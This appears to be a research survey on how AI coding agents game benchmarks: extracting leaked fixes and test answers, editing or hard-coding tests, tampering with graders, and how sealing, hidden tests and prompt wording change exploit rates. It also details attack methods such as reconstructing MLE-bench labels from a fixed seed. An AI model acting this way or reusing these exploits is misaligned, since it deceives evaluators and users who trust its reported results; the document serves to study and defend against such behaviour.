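| Condition | Exploit rate | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary environment | 6.5% | | |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% | 2.4 | 36.9% |
| Randomised outputs | 5.2% | 1.3 | 20.0% |
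| Hardened boundaries | 3.8% | 2.7 | 41.5% |
| Step verification | 4.4% | 2.1 | 32.3% |
| All four | 0.8% | 5.7 | 87.7% |

The combined exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, so it must have gone from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks the models completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The models evidently did not need the exploits to get most of their correct results.

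The reductions from the four measures, each used alone, add up to 8.5 points. This is more than the starting rate of 6.5%, so some exploits must be preventable by more than one measure. No single measure got the rate below 3.8%, so an evaluator who used only one would have left more than half of the exploits in place.

Reduced file access is the measure most directly relevant to extraction. It removed 2.4 of the 6.5 points, but leakage accounted for only about 1.6 if it made up 24% of exploits in the ordinary environment. So the measure probably also prevented exploits that begin with reading a checking script, like R1-Zero's.

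The 6.5% starting rate is a little puzzling because the rates Thaman gives for the 13 models average only 4.6%. The higher figure may include chains or harder versions of the tasks, where agents used exploits more often, but Thaman does not explain the difference. The relative falls probably apply to other settings more reliably than the absolute ones.

### Two models from the same base

The benchmark also compares two models in the same environment. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and their initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Both could read the same files, so file access cannot explain the gap.

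The result fits METR's suggestion that models pick up reward hacking when training rewards it. But the two models differ in everything DeepSeek did after the initial training, and Thaman presents the comparison as an association. For instance, R1-Zero's additional training may have encouraged exploits, but V3's may also have discouraged them. The gap is also weak evidence about extraction, since R1-Zero mostly skipped steps and tampered.

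The totals are more reliable than the breakdown by task family. Thaman's 95% confidence intervals are 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper gives V3 rates between 0.4% and 0.8% for individual families, but each model did ten instances per family, or 60 steps, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%.

### Sealing repository history and the web

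Cursor's study of SWE-bench Pro, cited earlier for its finding about Claude Opus 4.8, also included an experiment. Cursor sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer, which competes with the other models Cursor tested. It also has a benchmark built from private code, which gives it a commercial reason to criticise public ones. But Composer did badly in the experiment, so bias in Cursor's favour is less of a worry.

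*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, Cursor, June 2026) first describes an audit of 731 runs by Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning effort (Opus 4.8 Max). A language model read each task and transcript without being told whether the run had passed, and judged that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs. Across all 731 runs, the agent found the fix on the public web in 57% and took it from the repository's history in 9%.

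Cursor then ran the benchmark again with two restrictions. Like CAIS, it replaced the repository's history with a single commit until scoring. It also blocked internet access, except to a list of sites for installing software packages. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a relative drop of 16%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, a relative drop of 28%.

On SWE-bench Multilingual, the sealed environment had very different effects on successive versions of Claude Opus:

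| Model and reasoning effort | Ordinary score | Sealed score | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |

Opus 4.8 scored almost 15 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the ordinary environment but 6 points higher with the seals, so more than half of the apparent progress disappeared. The seals lowered Opus 4.8's score by 4 to 5 points at the lower reasoning effort settings, about half as much as at the maximum.

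Cursor did not test the two seals separately, so how much each contributed is unknown. Opus took fixes from the web far more often than from the history, which suggests that the network seal had the larger effect. But an agent that can't reach the web may search the history more carefully, in which case sealing only the web would have achieved less than the audit implies. Zheng and colleagues' experiment gives some support to this possibility. The prompt forbade network access and only the history was sealed, and Opus 4.7 lost 8 points, more than in any of Cursor's comparisons with both seals. However, the harnesses differed, and the 8 points come from single runs.

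### Why losing so many fixes cost only 14 points

Without those fixes, Opus 4.8 Max's score fell by 14.1 points, not by more than half, even though it had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. To work through the arithmetic in numbers of tasks, suppose that Cursor audited one run of each of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks and that these runs produced the 87.1% score.

The agent then passed 637 tasks and failed 94. It used a retrieved fix in 63% of the passes, or about 401, and solved the other 236 without one. In the sealed environment, it passed 73.0% of the tasks, or about 534. If it solved the same 236 again and failed the same 94, the remaining 298 passes came from the 401 tasks where it had retrieved the fix before, which means it solved about 74% of those without retrieving it.

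The conclusion holds even though an agent rarely solves exactly the same tasks twice. If the sealed agent had solved all 94 tasks it had failed before, it would still have had to solve at least 204 of the 401, about half. If it failed some of the 236 because it could no longer read documentation online, it must have solved more than 298 of the others.

Most of the retrieved fixes therefore probably went to tasks that the agent could have solved anyway. Anthropic found something similar on BrowseComp, where agents correctly answered eight of eleven flagged questions after it blocked the leaks. Looking up a fix takes a few commands, while working one out may take hundreds, so an agent may look one up even when it could solve the task itself.

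The estimate also assumes that the auditor judged the runs correctly and that the seals worked. If the auditor mistook some honest solutions for copies, fewer of the successes depended on a leak. The network seal had a possible gap, because the permitted sites distribute newer versions of some of the projects under test. CAISI had seen o3 get newer code this way, and Jain describes the restriction as a best effort. Neither seal could stop the model from remembering a fix from its training. The 74% may therefore include some answers that the agent remembered or still found, as well as ones it worked out.

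### Hidden, read-only and editable tests

The leak in the Cursor experiment was an accident of the benchmark's design. But programmers often have good reason to look at tests, so an evaluator who hides them takes away something useful. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this trade-off by giving agents different levels of access to the same tests.

The researchers used tasks that agents could pass only by violating the instructions. A language model altered the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. If the instructions implied that a function should return 4, for example, the altered tests might require 5, or both 4 and 5. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions rather than the tests, so they could count every pass as cheating. The version based on SWE-bench Verified has 349 tasks with one wrong expected value and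 349 with contradictory tests.

Unlike the agents in the earlier cases of answer extraction, this agent had permission to read the tests. But the tests supplied the values it needed to pass without following the instructions, just as a leaked test file would.

With full access, agents could pass by editing the tests, by writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the value needed to pass it, or by returning an object that counted as equal to anything. Some programs counted how often a test had called them and changed their output accordingly. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

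Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, so it helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1. Agents could still use the other methods, which require only knowledge of the expected values. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero. The few remaining passes seemed to come mostly from programs that accepted a wide range of behaviour and happened to satisfy the altered test.

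Hiding the tests also lowered agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks, whereas making them read-only did not. In Thaman's benchmark, hardening had almost no such effect. The likely reason for the difference is that an honest agent did not need the index file in the log task, but could use a test to learn what the project's developers meant by a vague bug report.

Feedback after each submission is another kind of access. Letting agents submit several times and telling them which tests had failed raised the average score on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues think that agents may be more inclined to cheat after an honest attempt has failed. The feedback also gives agents more chances to find a method of cheating that works. Because the cheating rate includes only successful attempts, we can't tell from it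 how much each effect contributed.

For the same reason, the near-zero rate with hidden tests does not show that agents were less willing to cheat. An agent cannot know that it should return 5 instead of 4 if it cannot see the test.

### MirrorCode before and after its redesign

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, tests whether an agent can rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. Its 25 target programs include command-line utilities, bioinformatics tools and interpreters for programming languages. One of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 largely rebuilt has about 16,000 lines of code and took the agent 14 hours. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

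According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the tasks, and used elaborate methods to extract the grading criteria from the testing software.

The current design lets the agent ask for as many correct outputs as it likes, except the ones that decide its score. The agent can run the original program on any input but cannot read the program's file. It also has documentation, example inputs and a tool that scores its work on the visible tests. The evaluator holds back about a third of the tests, and an agent must pass every test to solve the task. If a program had 1,000 tests and the agent stored the correct outputs for the 660 it could see in a lookup table, the table would still fail the other 340.

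A submission could also try to pass by calling the original program and returning its output. To prevent this, the harness runs the submission in a separate sandbox without the original program, and compares the logged outputs with the correct ones outside the sandbox where the agent worked.

Epoch AI then explicitly told agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded. Because these agents didn't have to decide whether cheating was acceptable, their failure is better evidence that the environment is secure than an absence of cheating in ordinary runs would be.

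The two results do not show how much the new version reduced cheating, because they measure different things. The 80% is how often an agent tried to cheat without being asked, while the later test counted successes by agents that had been told to cheat. Opus 4.6 might still try in 80% of runs on the new version and fail every time, and it might have often failed on the old version too. Neither design addresses the possibility that a model remembers the target program. Most of the targets are public programs that a model may have seen in training, and Epoch AI cannot rule out that memory helps, although agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation in its checks.

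### Whether the layout also changes attempts

In all of these experiments, restricting what the agent could reach made exploits less successful or lowered scores that had depended on them. It is less clear whether agents also attempted exploits less often.

The o3 log task is the clearest case of a change in behaviour. After Thaman removed the extra files, the same agent read through the log and solved the task honestly. It had found the precomputed index during a routine look through its folder, so it might never have thought to look for one if it hadn't been there. Removing the answer should make attempts of this kind rarer, because seeing the answer prompts them.

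Smaller details of an environment can also prompt an agent to search for the answer. In one of Cursor's runs, an agent was working on a bug reported in 2019 in jq, a program for processing data. It tried to reproduce the bug, but the sandbox's copy of jq was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that the developers had already fixed it and began looking for their fix. Installing a version from before the fix would have removed this clue, though the answer would still have been available.

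Other agents search even when there is nothing to find. Gui's experiment with sealed repositories, described earlier for its results on Opus 4.8, included eight other models, and nearly all of them tried to recover the fix. They typically tried to solve the problem honestly first. When they got stuck, they looked for later commits, then for deleted ones, and finally searched the whole disk. A DeepSeek model working on a Linux kernel bug reasoned that benchmarks often copy a full repository and reset it, so the fix might still be there. A GLM model remembered that a fix existed and tried to download it. When that failed, it retried the connection, checked the repository for later versions, and then worked out a fix itself.

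These agents seem to have acted on what they expected of benchmarks in general, much as o3 did when it looked for contest answers that did not exist. Sealing one environment does not change that expectation. But Gui did not run the same models with the fixes left in place, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether sealing made attempts rarer. Sealing may even have increased them, since an agent that finds the fix immediately has no reason to search the disk.

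The models also behaved differently in the same sealed environment. Of the nine FFmpeg and LLVM tasks that did not involve a build failure, Gui found suspicious searches by MiniMax M3.1 Flash in eight and by Kimi K2.7 Code in none. The layout and instructions were the same for both, so the difference must come from the models.

Atinafu and Cohen recorded attempts and successes separately, but for agents without an attack script, it is unclear whether attempts to alter the evaluation stopped or only stopped succeeding. None succeeded once the researchers computed the score with a clean copy of the code. They describe the attempts themselves as eliminated in the paper's summary, but describe a fall in successes in its discussion. A fall in successes is more plausible, because the agent could still edit its own copy of the evaluation script and had no obvious sign that doing so was useless.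 All of these attempts were tampering, so there was no extraction for the restrictions to reduce.

A restriction imposed during training can also affect an agent's later attempts. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team trained a coding model on tasks from public repositories, where later commits were known to leak the fixes. As training went on, agents found new ways to get the fixes, such as reconnecting the local repository to GitHub or downloading the history again. Agents needed the internet to install software and read documentation, so the team could not switch it off. Instead, the team blocked commands that combined a repository's address with a download tool, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. When the developers read transcripts afterwards, the behaviour had practically disappeared.

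In training, a failed attempt earns no reward, so the model should gradually stop making it. Blocking the same route when testing a finished model can stop an attempt from working, but the model does not learn from one run to the next. The Qwen result also combines a technical restriction with an explicit message, and the message may have discouraged agents by itself.

Harder tasks can also make agents more likely to exploit an environment, even when its layout stays the same. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits, and left the available shortcuts unchanged. An honest solution then typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models used exploits more often, including the two that had used none before: Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to 1.8% and Opus 4.5 to 1.2%. Changes this small could be chance for a single model, but not for all 13 at once. Gui's results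 fit this pattern, since the two tasks on which no model searched for a fix were among the easiest.

ImpossibleBench found the opposite: agents cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that were originally easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that cheating in a complicated project also takes a good understanding of the code. Their rate counts only cheating that worked, so agents could have tried just as often on the harder tasks and failed. Thaman's comparison is the better guide to what agents try, because the shortcuts were equally easy to use in both versions.

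Thaman's results are also weak evidence that hiding information can encourage some exploits. In chains of tasks, the exploit rate rose sharply at the fifth step, the first at which the grader uses data or checks that the agent cannot see. Agents could verify their own work until then, and Thaman thinks that losing this ability makes shortcuts more attractive. But longer chains also require more work and offer more chances to cheat, and the most common exploit in them was faking intermediate files, which is not extraction.

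Attempts are hard to count fairly across layouts. An agent that opens an answer file leaves a clear record in the log, but if the evaluator has removed the file, the same agent may do nothing more suspicious than list a folder, which counts as normal exploration under Thaman's rules. The recorded attempt rate would then fall even if the agent were just as inclined to use a leaked answer.

An evaluator could use a decoy to test whether an agent looks for answers because it sees a chance to get them. The same model would do the same tasks in three environments: one with a real answer file, one with no answer file, and one with a file that looked like an answer key but held wrong values. If the agent opened the decoy as often as the real file but rarely searched when there was no file, visible opportunities would be driving its attempts. If it searched equally often in all three, the attempts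 would come from habits or expectations the model already had, and removing the answer would protect the score without changing what the agent tried to do.

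## Experiments that change the instructions or the model

An evaluator who can't move an answer out of reach can still tell the agent not to take it. Several groups have tested whether this works by changing only the wording of the task, and others have compared models in the same environment. Most of these groups count all exploits together, so only some of their results are about extraction.

### Five wordings of one task

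METR tested o3 on Optimize LLM Foundry, the fine-tuning task in which an agent can copy the reference model's weights instead of training. It ran the model 20 times with each of four instructions added to the prompt and counted the runs in which o3's first response described a plan to reward hack. Rogero reprints the percentages. The 95% confidence intervals below are calculated from the counts using Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples.

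| Wording | Runs with a plan to hack | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 16 of 20 (80%) | 58–92% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 of 20 (95%) | 76–99% |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 (80%) | 58–92% |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 (70%) | 48–85% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 (70%) | 48–85% |

None of the instructions came close to stopping o3 from hacking, but samples of 20 are too small to detect a moderate effect. Hacking would have had to fall from 16 in 20 to 9 in 20 for a standard test to show less than a 5% probability of a difference that large arising by chance. If an instruction had prevented a quarter of the hacking, the test would probably not have detected it.

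The table is weak evidence that asking for intended methods made o3 hack more. The highest and lowest rates were 95% and 70%. If the wording made no difference, a gap this large between two given wordings would still arise about 9% of the time, and five wordings allow ten such comparisons. In the combined runs for the four added instructions, o3 planned to hack in 63 of 80 (79%), almost the same rate as under the original prompt.

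These counts cover plans, but an agent may drop a plan or start hacking only after an honest attempt fails. They include plans to tamper with the scoring as well as to copy the weights. OpenAI occasionally flagged a prompt as a breach of its usage policy, and METR repeated those runs. If the hacking itself triggered these flags, the true rates are higher.

The Alzheimer's wording said that Stanford researchers would use the script. METR took o3's 14 plans to hack as a sign that models might also do this in real work with serious consequences. But it conceded that o3 could probably tell the story was contrived, and might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

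### A threat of disqualification

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, the replication in which a judge marked all ten o3 runs as hacking, also tested changes to the prompt. Its author suspected that o3 had misunderstood the task and added a sentence saying that it couldn't just copy the reference model and had to train its own, but o3 hacked as before. Rewriting the whole prompt and listing a ban on copying among the requirements didn't help either.

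It did help to end the original prompt with a warning that any attempt to cheat would result in disqualification. With that warning, o3 hacked in only three of ten runs. In the other seven, it tried plausible ways to speed up the training, such as turning off a feature that saves memory but slows it down. A fall from ten hacked runs to three would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so it is unlikely to be luck, even though the author tried four changes to the prompt.

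The author chose this line because o3 had mentioned a scoreboard and an automatic grader, as if it were in a competition. A player who ignores a request to play fair may still worry about disqualification. But the threat would also work on a model that aimed only for a high score and had no concept of a competition.

In a final attempt, the author rewrote the task as a casual message from a colleague about to go to lunch. o3 went back to hacking. This counts against the idea that o3 hacked only because it treated the task as a competition, unless it recognized that the message was fake, as the author suspects.

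The account published by BlueDot, which ran the course, calls the effect of the threat brittle. The experiment covered one task and one model, and used a single language model as the judge. The account also does not give an exact count for the added sentence that failed.

### Planted answers and planted bugs

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoided the need for a judge by planting the exploits themselves. They had agents play text games such as Wordle, in which the player guesses a five-letter word, and gave them access to a simulated file system. In 13 games, a file in one of the folders contained the solution, and the software recorded whenever an agent opened it. In five, the game's source code contained a bug that the agent could exploit. Recording the two separately revealed how much extraction can differ from other exploits:

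| Model | Opened the solution file | Exploited the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% |
| GPT-5 Codex | 23.6% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% |
| Average of all 12 models | 12.7% | 34.8% |

Each rate is the share of three-game series in which the agent used the exploit at least once. GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file, yet it exploited bugs in more than a quarter of its series. Only Grok 4.1 Fast took answers more often than it exploited bugs. The two sets of games differ, which may explain part of the gap between the rates, but a model's overall exploit rate evidently doesn't predict well how often it extracts answers.

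Roth and colleagues also varied the prompt in three games, with five models. Some agents received only the rules of the game, some received an instruction to follow the rules, and some received an explicit ban on hacking and unintended behaviour. Hacking became less common as the prompts became stricter, but even the ban did not end it. Because the researchers combined the two exploits in this test, it is unclear how well the ban protected the solution file.

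Other prompts told agents they would be punished or replaced if they lost. These prompts had little effect, though the Claude and Gemini models hacked less often under the stronger threats. The results may differ from those of the o3 replication because these threats were for losing, whereas the threat of disqualification was for cheating.

### Leaks in the data

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted shortcuts in the data that agents had to model. Each agent received training data and a public test set, and tried to get the best possible score on the test set. The researchers then scored the submission on new data without the shortcut. If the agent had relied on the shortcut, its performance fell sharply. The three tasks leak different amounts of the answer:

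- In the near-duplicate task, every test row has four almost identical rows in the training data, with exactly the same target value. If those four rows have the value 3.7, so does the test row. This is a complete answer leak.
- In the entity-overlap task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, whose values are all higher or lower by a fixed amount that the other data can't predict. The same entities appear in both sets, so an agent can average an entity's known values. This leaks part of the answer, because each value also contains random noise.
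- In the no-signal task, every label is the result of a virtual coin flip, and the training data leaks nothing. An agent can reliably score above 50% only by fitting its predictions to the public test labels, either by reading them or by submitting many attempts for scoring.

Two language models judged about 1,260 runs by seven agents, and on average classified 57.1% as reward hacking. The rate was 72.5% for near-duplicates, 82.5% for entity overlap and 16.3% for the no-signal task.

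The overall figure excludes some cases of the behaviour closest to taking an answer from a file. The test file included the correct values, and the instructions allowed agents to use them only through the scoring program. In the no-signal task, agents often read them anyway and used them to choose between candidate models. The judges had instructions not to count this if the submitted solution did not contain the leak and did no better than chance on new data.

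The figure also includes behaviour that is hard to call cheating. The basic prompt contained an instruction to get the best score and no rule against looking up similar rows, a standard machine learning technique. Its sample experiment log included a prediction from group averages as something an agent might try. The judges also had to count submissions that reached the shortcut through ordinary optimisation, so an agent could have used a leak without noticing it and still been counted.

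In half the runs, Prasad and colleagues added a validity rule that required agents to reject any improvement that seemed to depend on leakage, duplication or entity overlap, and to report the problem. The hacking rate fell from 60.2% to 54.0%, a drop of 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 9.5). Much of this drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. The other six agents' rates fell by about 3 points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked more often with the rule than without it, though this could be chance.

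Asking agents to label each of their experiments as valid, invalid or unsure did not help either. Among the runs that logged at least one experiment, the rate was 55.6% without the labels and 56.3% with them.

Specific bans looked more effective in a small preliminary test with PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train a small language model to do well on a second benchmark. The normal rules forbid training on the second benchmark's test data, and agents did not cheat in any of the four runs with these rules. When Prasad and colleagues removed four rules against particular cheats, agents cheated in four of five runs, in several cases by training on the test set, which is extraction because the test set contains the answers. But the runs also differed in time limit and in the model the agent had to train, so the results are only suggestive.

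### Reasoning training and reasoning effort

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) studies what makes models more likely to exploit a score. It uses eight settings, most of which have no answer to extract. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. The setting closest to a leak is a multiple-choice question whose prompt identifies a wrong option that the grader favours. In another setting, the agent must summarise several articles, one of which is missing. The agent can read the scoring script, which shows that an invented summary will pass but contains no summary to copy.

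The researchers compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. All four exploited the settings more often after this training, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. An increase of 170% would raise a rate of 10% to 27%. The effect was much larger in coding settings, plausibly because the models' training included many coding problems. Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models, described earlier, is consistent with the overall increase. But some of the models had trouble making progress in the more complicated settings before the training, so part of the increase may come from greater ability.

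Increasing reasoning effort had a weaker effect. All six models in this test exploited the settings more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced exploits. Turning reasoning off entirely did not reduce exploits by the two Claude models.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues got better results from instructions that named the exact exploit. These instructions lowered the exploit rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Exploits nearly disappeared in the sales setting but fell only a little in the coding settings. An evaluator can write such an instruction only after discovering the exploit, and by then removing the exploit may be safer.

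They also tried telling agents in the prompt to skip any task that couldn't be solved. The share of runs with an invented summary then fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it was 7%. A similar option was less effective in coding. An option to skip might help in cases such as o1-preview's broken container, where the agent had no working target to attack.

### Agents that can read their tests

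In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 difficult programming-contest problems. Each agent could read or edit any file in its working folder, which contained most of the tests and their expected outputs. The researchers held back up to ten tests.

On the 145 problems with clear requirements, agents rarely used the expected outputs to avoid solving the problem. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded test cases once. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so three times, and Google's Gemini CLI never did. On the other nine problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the task, Codex hard-coded test cases four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice.

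Hard-coding here means writing the expected outputs into the program or having the program read them from the test file. Both methods use the reference answers, but agents were allowed to open the test file, so Gabor and colleagues did not count opening it as hard-coding. They did not report the two methods separately.

Easy access to an answer is evidently not enough to make agents use it. In Optimize LLM Foundry, o3 could gain much more by copying the weights than by any honest method. In a programming contest, however, a correct program already passes every test, so an agent that can write one gains nothing from the expected outputs. The agents also had only ten minutes per problem, which may have left them little time to give up on an honest solution and try something else.

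The rate on the nine flawed problems may also be high because the expected outputs were often correct answers, just not the only ones. When Zhong and colleagues used tests with wrong expected outputs on similar problems, GPT-5 almost never cheated and Sonnet 4 did so in about 5% of cases. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to hard-code a correct answer than a wrong one, though nine problems are too few to be sure.

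They also tested ten models in the same harness, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no clear trend over time, although Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable. This could mean that the newer models are more honest, or that they can solve more of the problems and would still hack on harder ones. Roth and colleagues' results make the second explanation plausible, since most of the models they tested hacked more often as the games got harder.

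### Whether models know that the shortcut is unwanted

METR argues that o3 understood what its users wanted and acted against it. The main evidence is that o3 said in ten answers that its graphics-chip plan did not fit the user's intention, but METR asked only after o3 had produced the plan. The answers show that o3 could recognise the conflict when someone pointed to it, but not whether it had thought about the user's intention while planning.

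Reasoning written during the task is better evidence. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) gave five models 20 small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. Two Claude models never cheated. The other three, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of their runs, by editing the test or making a special case for it. Their reasoning identified the contradiction in 95% of cases, but they clearly disclosed it to the user in only 27%.

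Ozer and Nti's prompt told agents to follow the specification, but also said that a task counted as accepted when all the tests passed. A model can notice such a contradiction without knowing which side the user would choose. When the researchers added one sentence saying that the specification took priority, none of the 280 runs across seven models involved cheating. Most of these agents had apparently interpreted the unclear instructions in favour of the tests, but followed clear ones. A warning that a human auditor would review every file change had no reliable effect.

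Misunderstanding is a weaker explanation for o3's hacking, because o3 continued after the replication's prompt explicitly banned copying the reference model. METR had also tested its tasks on people to check that the instructions were clear. If the instructions were misleading, more than one person should have misread them and hacked as o3 did. But METR acknowledges that people might have behaved more like the models if they hadn't had easier ways to cheat.

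METR also considers whether models treat evaluations as games in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. This explanation is most plausible in security tasks, where the agent is supposed to break into something. It is also compatible with o3's ten answers, because a player can admit that the designer didn't intend a trick and still think it fair. Rogero cites a related result from Thaman's benchmark, where agents explained their reasons in 72% of the runs with exploits and often described the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

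A model might also recognise what the user wants but give more weight to what the grader prefers. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers trained o3 to hold certain beliefs about what users and graders preferred. When these preferences conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader's, and this tendency grew as its training progressed. Such a model could correctly answer a question about the user's intention and still copy the weights.

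Roth and colleagues see repetition as a sign of intent. In series of ten Wordle games, agents often played several games before first opening the solution file, but after that they almost always opened it again, which makes an accident unlikely. However, the prompt for the main Wordle tests did not forbid reading other files, and an agent that thought it was allowed to open the file would also keep doing so.

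BaitBench has some of the clearest evidence of agents knowingly breaking a rule. A language model read what the agents had written in 681 runs that both judges had marked as hacking. It found some awareness in 92.4% of them, but this included general remarks about overfitting. The agent explicitly questioned whether its method was valid in only 16.6%. Prasad and colleagues also compared 238 pairs of matching runs in which the agent hacked both with and without the rule about validity. The agent explicitly questioned its method in 9.7% of the runs without the rule and 26.5% of those with it. So in about 63 runs, an agent that had been told to reject such shortcuts wrote that its method was questionable and submitted it anyway.

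## Deliberate attacks on benchmarks, and designs that keep the answer outside

A deliberate attack can prove that a benchmark leaks answers, but not that ordinary agents would use the leak. Wang and colleagues say this about their own attacks on ten benchmarks and add that a model might find some of their exploits hard to build in a real run.

### The Berkeley audits

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, where Wang and colleagues work, had published an earlier audit in April 2026. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reported that without solving any tasks, the team's agent scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants, and OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a desktop computer.

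The following month, Wang and colleagues presented BenchJack, a tool that automates such audits. It takes a coding agent, Claude Code in these tests, through three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark works and where its grader reads anything that the agent under test can influence. It then searches the code for eight kinds of flaw, including answers shipped with the test. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it through the benchmark's official procedure, and revises it to pass as many tasks as possible. BenchJack reported 219 flaws. Its exploits got near-perfect scores on every benchmark except AgentBench, where they passed 300 of 903 tasks.

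BenchJack passed all 369 OSWorld tasks, within weeks of the April audit's attack reaching 73%. The earlier score was probably lower because the attack was weaker, though a newsletter article about the audit, *Every Major Agent Benchmark Just Got Hacked. Here’s What Still Holds Up*, had taken it as a sign that OSWorld's partial isolation was helping.

Most of these exploits did not need a reference answer because they tampered with the grading, by forging test results, writing the score file or running code inside the grader. Wang and colleagues found reference answers within the agent's reach on five of the ten benchmarks, but they list disclosed answers as a main cause on only two, WebArena and MLE-bench. BenchJack's instructions were to find a simple exploit that worked on as many tasks as possible. The same forged verdict can work on every task, whereas an agent has to look up each answer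 separately. The near-perfect scores therefore do not reliably show how many benchmarks leak their answers.

### How WebArena and MLE-bench disclosed their answers

WebArena has 812 tasks that an agent completes in a web browser. The grader's settings file for each task includes the correct answer. These files were on the same machine as the agent's browser, which could open local files as well as websites. The agent could go to a file's address, read the answer and submit it.

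In tasks where a language model judges the answer, the attack used a stand-in model that also served as the judge and approved everything. A real agent couldn't do this, but it could read the answer in the settings file and submit that to the judge.

Wang and colleagues had another coding agent repair each benchmark and then attacked it again. In WebArena, the repair moved the answers to separate files and stopped the browser from opening local ones. BenchJack's next exploit passed only 52 tasks, without reading any answers. It submitted the same text every time, which contained every whole number from 0 to 999 and words such as "yes" and "no". For some tasks with a one-word answer, the grader accepted any response that contained the right word or number. Within three rounds of repairs, BenchJack could no longer find a working exploit.

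MLE-bench was much harder to repair. It consists of past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, in which the agent trains a model on labelled data and predicts the labels of a test set. The benchmark makes its test sets by splitting data that Kaggle has already published. It kept the test labels in the agent's container, in a folder the agent did not have permission to open. But the script that split the data was also in the container and used a fixed random seed, so running it on Kaggle's public data would reproduce the test set with its labels. BenchJack won 74 of 75 competitions this way without needing to open the protected folder.

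The repair removed the folder from the container, and the second attack also had a new random split each time. BenchJack still won 74. The test rows still had their original Kaggle identifiers, so the exploit looked them up in the public data. For example, if a test row had passenger number 512, the exploit found passenger 512 in Kaggle's file and copied the label. The exploit could also match rows by their other columns, so removing the identifiers would not have been enough.

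BenchJack had to download Kaggle's data for this, although its instructions prohibited downloading files to cheat. The leak is still real, because ordinary agents also had internet access in the container. The repair kept that access so that agents could reach their language models.

One round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits across the ten benchmarks, but new exploits still passed most of the tasks on six of the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found that repairs lasted best when the grader read data produced by a different user account, process or container from the agent's. This finding mainly applies to tampering. For extraction, it matters more where the expected values are kept during grading.

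### What common arrangements leave readable

Some evaluators keep the answers in the agent's container and protect them with file permissions. This protection fails if the agent gains administrator rights, as Claude Mythos Preview did with sudo. The original MLE-bench layout failed even without such a breach, because the agent could reconstruct the protected labels.

Other evaluators add the answers only after the agent has stopped. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 60 software-engineering tasks from the data company Surge AI. It grades each task in the agent's own container, but copies in the grading criteria only after the agent's turn ends. The agent has no repository history beyond the starting commit and can reach only its language model over the network. The benchmark also records signs of tampering, such as altered system packages.

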